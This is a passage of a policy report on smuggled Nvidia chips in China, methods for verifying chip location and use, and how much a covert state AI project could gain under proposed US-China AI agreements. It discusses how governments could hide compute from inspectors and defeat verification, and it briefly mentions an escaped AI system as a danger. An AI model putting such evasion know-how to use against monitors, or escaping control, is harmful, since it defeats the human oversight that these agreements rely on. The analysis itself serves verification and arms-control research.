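The 3 percent figure makes smuggling look negligible, but it is the wrong number for judging how much of the American lead the smuggling used up. The compute lead is a ratio between two countries. Smuggling increased China's side of that ratio by half, however many chips the rest of the world owns. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's compute, its lead fell from 12 to one to eight to one. (The seven to one given earlier uses a slightly higher estimate of China's share.)

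At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a country's compute increases by half in a little over five months, so smuggling moved China's compute forward by about five months. The remaining eight-to-one US lead in compute equals about 27 months of growth. If the capability lead shrinks in proportion to the compute lead, which is the same doubtful assumption as before, smuggling has shortened the US lead in models by about one to one and a half months.

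| Smuggled compute (H100e) | Increase in China's stock | China's share of world compute | Gain in months of compute growth | Loss of US capability lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 22% | 7% | 3 | 0.3–0.7 |
| 660,000 | 50% | 9% | 5 | 0.8–1.6 |
| 1.6 million | 121% | 13% | 10 | 1.9–3.8 |

Part of this gain was known because some of the smuggling became public. An analyst who knew China's lawful supply and every public smuggling case would still have underestimated its compute by about three months of growth.

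The world share is more useful for judging the American advantage in running AI on a large scale. The United States has 72 percent and China has 9 percent. That advantage is still large, so the smuggling so far looks tolerable in a long economic or military contest.

Where the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the number of chips matters more than either percentage. 660,000 H100e is about as much compute as the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025, more than 300 times the cluster that DeepSeek used to train V3, and five times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that China devotes to training. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) compares a lower estimate, just over 450,000 smuggled chips, to one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers. A small fraction of those chips would be enough for many dangerous projects.

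These comparisons assume that someone could gather the smuggled chips in one place, which would be difficult. Many entered China in batches of a few dozen to a few thousand, and Nvidia does not service them. But Chinese developers want these chips most for training, so they may be more useful than their share of rated speed suggests.

Some banned chips seem to have reached leading companies. Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though the company disputes the filings. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could become useful for detecting what hardware a developer used, but the type of chip alone does not reveal whether the developer smuggled it or rented it abroad.

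### Checks that could raise the detection rate

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to find out where chips are, who has them and what the owners use them for. They rated each check by their own judgement, without testing it, and gave the highest rating for effectiveness to only three, all of which deal with location.

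One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Advanced chips already contain a secret key that proves their identity. Engineers have built a basic version of the check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the value of a single diverted order.

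The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it would not track a shipment in transit. But if a chip sold to a Thai data centre had not responded for months, that would be a reason to investigate. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a capable adversary could interfere with the measurements and recommend combining them with other checks.

Random return requests are simpler. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study), so removing a few more should not disrupt them much.

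Random checks are more likely to detect large losses than small ones. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been missing, requests to see five randomly chosen chips would have had a 90 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only one chip in a hundred had been missing, BIS would have needed about 230 requests for the same chance. Checks that are likely to catch large losses, even if they miss small ones, come close to the standard of adequate verification. But BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip.

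Physical inspections also received the highest rating, but they are expensive and intrusive, and they can fail. The Super Micro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors during a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines run. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake.

The researchers rated paperwork checks lower. They gave a low rating to tracing chips through export documents and to checking whether a customer's business matches its stated use for the chips. They gave a medium rating to closer scrutiny of who owns the buyer, which can prevent a violation before a sale but cannot show what happens to the chips afterwards.

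One proposal for rented chips is to audit how much computation each cloud company supplies to each customer. An auditor would multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the customer used and the time they ran. This would replace guesses like the range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e with a count, but only if cloud companies shared their records so that auditors could add up a customer's use across all of them.

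The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald do not think even that would be enough for the bureau to do all this alone, so they want accredited private auditors to do much of the work. No accreditation system exists yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

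Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement on AI. They would be most useful for chips that have been sold, registered and connected. Smuggled chips already in China are not on any American register, and Huawei's chips would need a separate system that Beijing agreed to. International nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq. They failed to detect a secret weapons programme there in the late 1980s, partly because they relied so heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities.

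## What a covert project could gain under an AI agreement

Under an AI agreement, the main cheating risk would be a government hiding chips from inspectors, rather than smugglers. No such agreement exists, so estimates of how far a covert project would get come from models and scenarios. The most detailed is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Plan A* estimates that a covert Chinese project would need more than a decade to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That estimate hardly depends on the American lead over China.

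### How Plan A would find the chips

*Plan A* is a recommendation written as a story. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow down, have the infrastructure for their deal ready in 2030, and reach superintelligence in 2040. If the race had continued, companies would have built superintelligence around 2030 or 2031.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the text, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. They would raise a common ceiling on AI capability until the mid-2030s. Then they would pause, with systems about as capable as the best human experts, while researchers worked out how to make more powerful ones safe.

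Alexander considers new chips easy to control because only a few companies design or make them. Existing chips are a little harder to find. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through customer records from companies like Nvidia and TSMC. By Alexander's account, this would find 98.5 percent of them.

The missing 1.5 percent is slightly above the range in the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects. The supplement assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins. It estimates that China could then hold 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might suspect a project of that size long before they could prove it existed.

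In the branch of the story where China attempts a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e. That is 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, which is towards the lower end of the range. A reader who checked the supplement found a median of 1.5 million H100e, three times as much. One author replied that this figure did not yet account for detection. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains quite uncertain about them.

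### Why it would take more than a decade

The covert project in the story would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. Another reader was baffled that the project would need 14 years, because the deal starts roughly a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, which gives the open effort 200 times as much compute as the covert one. Taking 14 years to do one year's work corresponds to a speed of about 0.07 in the earlier model of tolerable cheating, which is slower than any case in that model's table.

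A project with 200 times less compute is therefore only about 14 times slower. If speed varied with the square root of compute, which roughly fits those two numbers, a project with 1.5 million H100e would need about eight years, and one at the top of the supplement's range (2.8 million) about six. Both estimates extrapolate from one data point, which is weak support. Alexander says that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade", so either the authors' model is less sensitive to compute than the square root implies, or he has applied their conclusion to too large a stock of compute.

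The decade is useful only because the plan schedules open superintelligence for 2040, four years before the covert project would finish. If the two governments paused until 2050 instead, the covert project would finish first unless someone found it. Alexander lists this risk among the main reasons not to go too slowly.

The authors expect someone to find a covert project. In a passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, they put the chance that such a project stays hidden and progresses fast enough at less than 10 percent. In the story, lie detectors and better monitoring make both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. One author thinks such lie detectors are only about two-thirds likely in a world like the story's. The authors think detection is very likely even without the new technology, though they are less sure.

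The result also depends on the deal starting early. In the story, it begins about a year before AI systems can take over coding at the AI companies. One author says that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after that, presumably because a covert project could then copy the automated programmers and run them on its hidden chips from the first day.

Chip failures could slow the project further. Avellar and Grunewald cite a failure rate of nine chips a year in every 2,000, which would leave about 94 percent of the stock working after 14 years. One critic thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would ruin a 14-year project that could not replace them. Failures probably rise with age, so the true rate may lie between these two estimates.

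### Algorithms that anyone can read

Under *Plan A*, AI companies have to publish their algorithms, though not their model weights. A covert project could read all of these algorithms, so the long delay depends on there being few new ones to copy, rather than on secrecy.

The authors give several reasons to expect that. Companies would invest less in discoveries that they had to share with competitors. Regulators would steer them towards improving AI through bigger training runs, which a project with few chips cannot imitate. And some improvements, such as huge collections of training exercises or methods that work only at large scale, are hard to copy from a published paper.

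A rough calculation suggests that regulators would have to slow algorithmic progress by more than half to delay a covert project by more than a decade. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen threefold each year, according to an estimate that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses for its own proposal. At that rate, a project with one two-hundredth of the open effort's compute would need just under five years to match what the open effort could do at the start. It would need nearly ten years if algorithms improved half as fast, and 14 if they improved at about a third of the historical rate. This calculation leaves out a lot, including the covert project's own discoveries.

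One critic of the plan doubted that regulators could manage even that. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics suspect the company's model has become smarter, but an overworked American regulator takes weeks to raise the matter. By then European and American companies have copied the method, nothing terrible has happened, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The critic guessed that this kind of regulation could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments far more to control physical things like chips and factories.

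The authors have partly accepted this. According to a participant in the discussion, one of them agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because publication alone would not be enough.

A sudden breakthrough in algorithms would be worse than steady progress. The human brain may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so, as one reader pointed out, 1.5 million H100e would match at least 1.5 million brains. If someone discovered how to learn as efficiently as a brain does, the hidden chips would be plenty. An author replied that this was an argument for the plan, which limits algorithms because, unlike chips, they spread. That is fair for gradual improvements, but a breakthrough can come with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by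 about 7.2 times on its own, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

Some supporters of the plan would rather limit compute and let algorithms improve. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised the original version for building up "dry tinder", meaning chips that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. Building fewer chips would reduce that danger, but it would also leave the open effort with a smaller advantage over the covert project. The covert project would also have more new algorithms to read.

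### A margin that both countries share

The United States would give up most of its capability lead under *Plan A*, because both countries would develop AI up to the same ceiling and everyone would have access to the resulting systems. Alexander thinks this is one reason China would sign, since it is losing the race and would welcome "an enforced tie". When a reader asked whether the pause would use up the whole American lead, an author replied, without defending the lead, that by 2040 both sides would be confident that no covert project existed.

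The safety margin in this plan is the ratio of declared compute to hidden compute, about 400 to one overall and 200 to one in research. Chinese chips in audited data centres count towards this margin as American ones do, and it also protects China against a secret American project. The ratio makes a covert project slow and leaves its systems heavily outnumbered. One author said that 100,000 hidden chips would not give a country much of a strategic advantage in a world with so much declared compute.

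This margin also has gaps, because a cheater could misuse chips it has declared. One critic pointed to a footnote in which the paper concedes that research could be hidden within monitored channels. Misusing 0.5 percent of the compute declared for research would double the covert project's compute.

The plan's system of deterrence could also eliminate the margin. It relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres, and puts American ones in places like Mongolia, within China's reach. If the agreement ended with each country destroying the other's data centres, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e might be the largest left.

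By *AI 2040*'s own estimates, the agreement is far more likely to break down than a covert project is to succeed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that *AI 2040* gives about a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Its individual authors also give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening at all. Friedman's main objection is that a scenario cannot test a policy while assuming the political change that the policy needs. This is less damaging to the covert project analysis, which assumes the two countries have signed. But the estimate of how much China could hide also assumes competent American enforcement, and the record on smuggling gives little reason to count on that.

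China would benefit from an agreement that slowed the United States down even if it never cheated, so that benefit comes from signing rather than from a covert project. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that the slowdown alone would be a win for China, whether or not its covert project succeeded.

### Where a small hidden stock matters more

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their proposed agreement would stop AI progress altogether, for decades if necessary. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 used, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100e in one place or on one network (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them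 in a monitored facility. The agreement would also outlaw research towards more capable general AI. It would give up the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list among its drawbacks.

The limit of 16 H100e is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would take four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Larger hidden clusters would get there much faster. The table shows how long they would take to reach 10²⁴ operations and to repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶. It assumes that all the chips are connected and run at half their top speed.

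| Hidden compute (H100e) | Time to reach MIRI's limit | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 4 months |
| 500,000 | 67 minutes | 23 days |

A thousand hidden chips could therefore break the central rule of MIRI's agreement within a month. Under that agreement, the declared chips only run existing models and do other approved work, so they do not keep the frontier ahead of a cheater, however many there are. Scher and colleagues write that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not just their proportion. Under *Plan A*, a thousand hidden chips would hardly matter, because the open effort would keep advancing with 100,000 times as much compute.

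This is also why they want to ban research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster inspectors had to watch would shrink from 16 H100e to less than one within three years, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

A government running a covert project would ignore the research ban, so enforcement would depend on detecting violations. Scher and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblowers to help, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. This check would miss a government that used its new methods only on hidden chips.

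The AI Futures Project team discussed a similar case, in which governments shut down AI development and dismantle the chip industry. One author imagined a covert project in 2040 with 100,000 chips and algorithms it has made 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. The project is a few years from automating AI research, while long negotiations over how to restart open development are still unresolved. The author did not think it obvious whether this world would be safer than *Plan A*.

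The critic who favoured dismantling the industry was less worried about a covert project. The critic argued that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chipmaking machines would probably not want one, and that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding it, after which other countries would bomb it. Even a very capable secret system would need factories and robots to become powerful, which would be easy to spot in a world with few of them. In the world of *Plan A*, however, it could try to seize some of the existing compute and robots.

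This is a good argument about military conquest, but neither an escaped AI system nor a biological weapon requires an army of robots.

Scher and colleagues also considered destroying the existing chips. A country trying to break out of the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to stop it. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted that this would shorten the warning time.

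### Smuggled chips and hidden chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled by the end of 2025 made up about 3 percent of the world's compute. That is twice the most that China could plausibly hide according to *Plan A*'s supplement. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the supplement is too optimistic.

The world total changes most of all, from about 22 million H100e in 2025 to the 200 million that *Plan A* expects at the start of 2029. The 660,000 smuggled H100e were 3 percent of the 2025 total but would be 0.33 percent of the 2029 total. Epoch AI's full interval, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, would be roughly 0.15 to 0.8 percent, which falls inside the supplement's range. To keep a 3 percent share, the smuggled stock would have to grow to 6 million H100e, which is 12 times what the covert project has in the story.

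Smuggled chips would also not necessarily be hidden under an agreement. Smugglers concealed them from American officials, but many are probably running in the data centres of ordinary Chinese companies, and China could declare them if it signed an agreement. China could also hide chips that it had bought lawfully or made itself, which no estimate of smuggling includes. And the 660,000 include chips from cases that investigators already know about, while the supplement counts only what China could keep without the United States getting clear evidence.

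Still, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 probably exceed the 500,000 H100e in the story. Beijing could leave these chips off its declaration and collect them from the companies that use them, so it might not need to divert any from lawful buyers. Many people at those companies would know, and the chips would be several years old by 2030, but American sales records would not show where they had gone.

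### What export controls would contribute

Export controls could help either agreement by leaving China fewer chips to hide. If China had 10 percent of the world's 200 million H100e in *Plan A*, its covert project would use 2.5 percent of its national stock, or 500,000 H100e. If China had a third of the world's compute, hiding the same fraction would give the project about 1.7 million. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a bigger project needs more buildings, power and staff, which make it easier to find.

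Companies' sales records may be more valuable. Scher and colleagues would start the search for existing chips with several years of records from chip designers, distributors and server makers. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. Inspectors could check a sample of the records, which would be less intrusive than reading them all.

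The trail of a smuggled chip may end at a front company in Malaysia or Thailand. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China, and suggest watching repair shops and smuggling networks to find them. They also suggest that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for secret use. Governments could also bundle location checks with security updates, though owners could refuse to install the updates.

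The controls can therefore make a later agreement harder to verify as well as easier. When Nvidia sells an H200 under license, China gains compute, but Nvidia has a record of the buyer. If a ban leads the same customer to buy from a smuggler, China still gets the chip and Nvidia has no record of who bought it. Strict rules with weak enforcement could therefore be worse than licensed sales for an agreement that depends on the ratio of declared to hidden compute. Licensed sales would do more harm if the agreement depended on the American lead, because every extra chip in China narrows that lead, whether or not it is recorded.

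Better enforcement would help in both cases. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that Congress and BIS close the gaps in the chip controls and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. American agencies would need such methods most for Chinese-made chips, whose sales records are in China. MIRI's agreement would also keep export controls but aim them at countries that refused to join, and China would be one of the governments enforcing them.

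## Whether a wide lead gives China more reason to cheat

Estimates of what China could gain from a covert AI project don't show whether it would start one. One argument, which this report calls the provocation argument, is that chip controls make a covert project more likely because they make advanced chips scarce in China, which raises the reward for evading the controls. On this argument, a government that lags far behind also has less to lose if an AI agreement collapses, and it will distrust any limit that makes its lag permanent.

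There is good evidence for the claims about scarcity and rewards, which concern companies and smugglers. The claims about what Beijing would lose or distrust are much harder to check, because the United States and China have no agreement on limiting AI for Beijing to break.

### Why scarcity rewards smugglers

The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, which gives a rough idea of the reward for evading them. If black-market prices carried the same markup, about $375 million of every $1 billion in sales would be due to the controls, enough to pay for many shell companies and a lot of false paperwork. A Chinese distributor told the *Financial Times* that "given the huge profit, arbitrators will always find a way", as quoted in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

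Beijing has also contributed to the scarcity by limiting purchases of Nvidia chips to help Chinese chipmakers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government desperate for compute would presumably have let its companies buy every H200 they could get, so Chinese companies seem to feel the shortage more than Chinese leaders do.

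### What Beijing would have to lose

A little algebra helps to separate the claims about the Chinese government. Suppose an agreement is worth V to China, a successful covert project would add G, and the project has a probability p of succeeding before anyone exposes it. Suppose also that a failed attempt costs China the agreement and nothing else. Complying is then worth V and cheating is worth p × (V + G), so cheating pays when

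p × G > (1 − p) × V.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* puts a covert project's chance of success below 10 percent and concludes that the project would not be worth starting. At exactly 10 percent, cheating would be worthwhile only if G were more than nine times V. That condition is hard to meet if China values the agreement highly. But if V is close to zero, even a small chance of success is enough to justify cheating, so the conclusion depends on how much China values the agreement as well as on how well inspectors do their job.

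A wide American lead could just as easily make V large as small, whereas the provocation argument is mostly a claim that it makes V small. Anthropic expects the lead to reach 12 to 24 months if the United States closes the loopholes in its controls, compared with roughly four to eight months now. On those figures, a freeze today would keep China from falling another four to 20 months behind. A common cap would be even better for China, which could then catch up without cheating. The trailing country gains most from a mutual limit and would lose most if its own cheating ended that limit.

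This reply depends on Beijing expecting the controls to work. If Chinese leaders believe their chipmakers will soon catch up, they lose little by waiting, and a freeze would turn a temporary deficit into a lasting one. V would then be small because of China's confidence in its own industry, not because of the size of the lead.

The lead also affects G. The slow covert project in the earlier model would overcome a six-month lead but not a 12-month one, so against the longer lead China would risk exposure and still be behind. A wide lead therefore makes cheating less attractive if China's aim is to overtake the United States.

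But a government can want a covert capability that falls far short of its rival's. North Korea's nuclear arsenal has made attacking the country much more dangerous, even though it has never come close to matching the American one. A hidden AI system that could find flaws in American infrastructure might be very valuable to a country that had no other way of deterring the United States. If deterrence were the goal, being far behind would increase G. The provocation argument is most convincing in these cases, where the danger also begins at a fixed level of capability and a lead gives the least protection.

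Parity with the United States would not remove the temptation to cheat either. The Soviet Union ran its illegal biological weapons programme while at rough nuclear parity with the United States, and Russia broke the INF Treaty while New START held both countries to equal numbers of deployed warheads. At parity, even a few months of covert progress in AI would put the cheater ahead, so narrowing the US lead to make China more content would remove one motive for cheating but strengthen another.

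A government that resents an unequal limit can refuse to sign, which is easier and safer than signing and then hiding a data centre. Resentment is therefore more likely to prevent an agreement than to lead to a broken one. The exception is a government that cares little about the limit and signs to get something else, such as lower tariffs.

### The H20 ban as a test of evasion

In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it said it would allow them again. If scarcity leads to more smuggling, smuggling should have risen during those three months and fallen afterwards.

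The *Financial Times* found that over $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips were sold in China in the three months after the United States tightened the rules. Its reporters relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals. According to Engadget's summary of the investigation, middlemen and data centre operators were selling ready-built server racks, and some dealers advertised theirs on social media using photographs of boxes with Supermicro and ASUS logos. Both companies denied knowing how their products had got there. Nvidia said that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", because it services and supports only authorised products.

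This is not strong evidence for the provocation argument, because there is no comparable figure for the three months before the ban. The $1 billion in sales that the *Financial Times* traced amounts to about 56,000 H100e at the server prices in the Super Micro case, and fewer at black-market prices. That is below the quarterly average of 78,000 H100e implied by ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling for 2025. The traced sales are a minimum, so the true total could have been well above average, but the reporting doesn't show a jump.

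The difference in products also weakens the test. The ban covered the H20, while the dealers were mainly selling the much faster B200, along with the H100 and H200. The United States had already banned all three. Some buyers may have turned to smugglers because they could no longer get H20s, but others would have wanted B200s anyway, and Nvidia was making many more of them by spring 2025 than a few months earlier.

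Some of the chips were probably on their way before the ban. American prosecutors allege that $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China in April and May 2025, but a smuggling ring needs time to order servers, have them built and ship them through another country. A sharp rise in black-market prices after April would have been better evidence that the ban increased demand.

The episode shows that Chinese companies would pay a great deal for the best chips, and that dealers could supply them quickly and almost openly.

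Chip smuggling is very weak evidence about whether Beijing would break an AI agreement. The buyers were evading a foreign law, and being caught would mostly have cost them the chips, whereas a government that broke a treaty would lose whatever the treaty gave it.

Companies' demand for chips could still matter under an agreement. A government can sign in good faith while companies or provincial officials cheat without its permission. Hiding a few thousand chips becomes more profitable as chips get scarcer, and Beijing would have to police a trade it has so far had little reason to stop. If companies or officials hid chips this way, the United States would see Chinese chips missing from the declared total but might not be able to tell whether Chinese leaders knew.

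### Whether legal sales reduced smuggling

In December 2025, the United States loosened its controls by allowing sales of the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. If scarcity drives smuggling, this legal supply should reduce it.

There is no sign that smuggling fell in 2026, and SemiAnalysis's figures for suspicious server shipments suggest that it grew. But few legal chips arrived. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that the licensed chips were still not moving. Grunewald estimates that there are about 40,000 H200s in mainland China, which provide roughly one fifteenth of the compute that the suspicious shipments could have provided. Licensing sales apparently does not reduce smuggling when few chips are delivered, but 2026 was not a fair test of whether actual legal sales would.

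Even if H200s had been plentiful, legal sales might have replaced only part of the smuggling. A Chinese company that wants Blackwell chips for training has to smuggle them whether or not it can legally buy the previous generation. To remove the reward for smuggling altogether, the United States would have to sell China its best chips at normal prices, which would leave little of the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

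### Why inspections are hard on the weaker side

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the political scientists whose work Daley applies to AI, argue that arms control is so rare because the access a country needs to check another's compliance can also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement therefore needs a level of access that reassures one side without endangering the other, and for some weapons there is no such level.

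The problem is worst when satellites and spies cannot see enough from outside and when permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building. Daley illustrates this with a comparison from Vaynman and her colleague Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one use, so a country can count silos from space. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one will also see a company's commercial secrets. AI data centres fall between the two, because a large cluster is easy to see but the same chips can train a chatbot, analyse intelligence and run a military programme.

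Inspectors checking that a training run stayed below a limit might ask for chip inventories, records of how heavily the chips are used and details of how they connect. Daley points out that inspectors would also learn from this how quickly a country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. Even summary data could be revealing, since a pattern of outages would show how reliable a country's chips were. The other side could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

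The chip controls give China, as the weaker side, more to lose from inspections. If inspectors learned how often Huawei's chips failed or which parts were in short supply, BIS could use that information to decide what to restrict next. A full inventory would also show Washington exactly how large its lead was, which China may prefer to hide if it fears it is weak.

Smuggled chips give China a more specific reason to cheat. If China declared them, inspectors could read their serial numbers and American investigators could trace who had sold them. China would lose its suppliers, and some of the people involved could go to prison. If China left the chips out of its declaration, it would breach the agreement on the first day. This is probably the most direct way the export controls could lead to cheating on a treaty, and it could happen even if Beijing had no resentment or grand ambition.

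The United States might solve this problem with an amnesty, promising not to use anything learned from inspections to enforce its export laws, at least for chips imported before the agreement. Beijing would have to believe the promise. Daley would rather not depend on trust in the inspector. He wants monitoring systems that report only whether the inspected country is complying and let that country check what information they have transmitted. He regards it as conjecture that such systems could work against a state trying to defeat them.

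Inspections would reveal American secrets too. American developers have more methods worth copying, so a Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn more than an American inspector in a Chinese one. China would still welcome monitoring if it feared being surprised by American progress more than it feared revealing its own weaknesses. The chip controls increase both fears, since they slow China down and give the United States a way to use what it learns from inspections.

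### The AI talks of 2026

China and the United States talked about AI throughout 2026 while the chip controls stayed in place. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI at that meeting.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip export controls were kept out of the discussion. Yet looser controls were among Xi's main requests that week (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and they were the subject China most wanted to link to talks on safety.

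After the leaders met in Washington a few days later, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the Chinese statement as light on details. On the morning of the talks, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

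*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. Daley has recommended similar cooperation on verification, with joint technical exercises starting before either government has a negotiating position to defend. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests, which he considers far too slow for AI.

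BIS issued its rule on remote access six days after that speech and three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the use of American law against conduct in other countries. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, also accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation.

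Both ministries also said that the rule went against understandings between the two countries, which the commerce ministry attributed to the two leaders personally. Neither ministry named the understandings. Governments make such complaints routinely, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But a similar dispute could arise under an AI agreement. If the United States tightened the chip controls while the agreement was in force, China could say, perhaps sincerely, that the Americans had broken the bargain first, so the agreement would have to state which new controls it allowed.

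The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention guardrails or chips.

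The next day Bessent announced a more definite result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

He may be right, because the commitments made so far require very little. A country would not speed up its AI progress by failing to report an incident, and nobody has proposed a way to check whether a human approved a military decision. Neither commitment limits training or chips, so the US does not need its lead as a margin against violations. Compliance with them would not show whether China would keep to a limit that slowed its AI progress.

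The talks count against the simplest version of the provocation argument, in which chip controls make China unwilling to cooperate at all. BIS issued the rule on a Monday, China protested on Tuesday, and Xi received Trump on Thursday. China can also retaliate openly, as it did in 2025 when it put export controls on rare earths in response to American tariffs. American officials were still trying to restore the supply more than a year later. With that option, China has less need to retaliate by secretly breaking an AI agreement, though it might still cheat to gain an advantage.

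### Keeping, spending or trading the lead

The United States can use its lead in a negotiation in three ways, but it can use each month of that lead for only one of them.

The United States can keep its lead by leaving the controls in place and agreeing only to measures that do not slow American AI. This is the current policy. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that American companies needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Keeping the lead preserves the margin, but it gives China little reason to accept limits of its own. It also leaves the United States with fewer penalties for cheating. Daley suggests suspending access to the other country's markets as one response to a violation, but the United States cannot threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. It could still threaten to end the tariff truce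 or withdraw the H200 licences.

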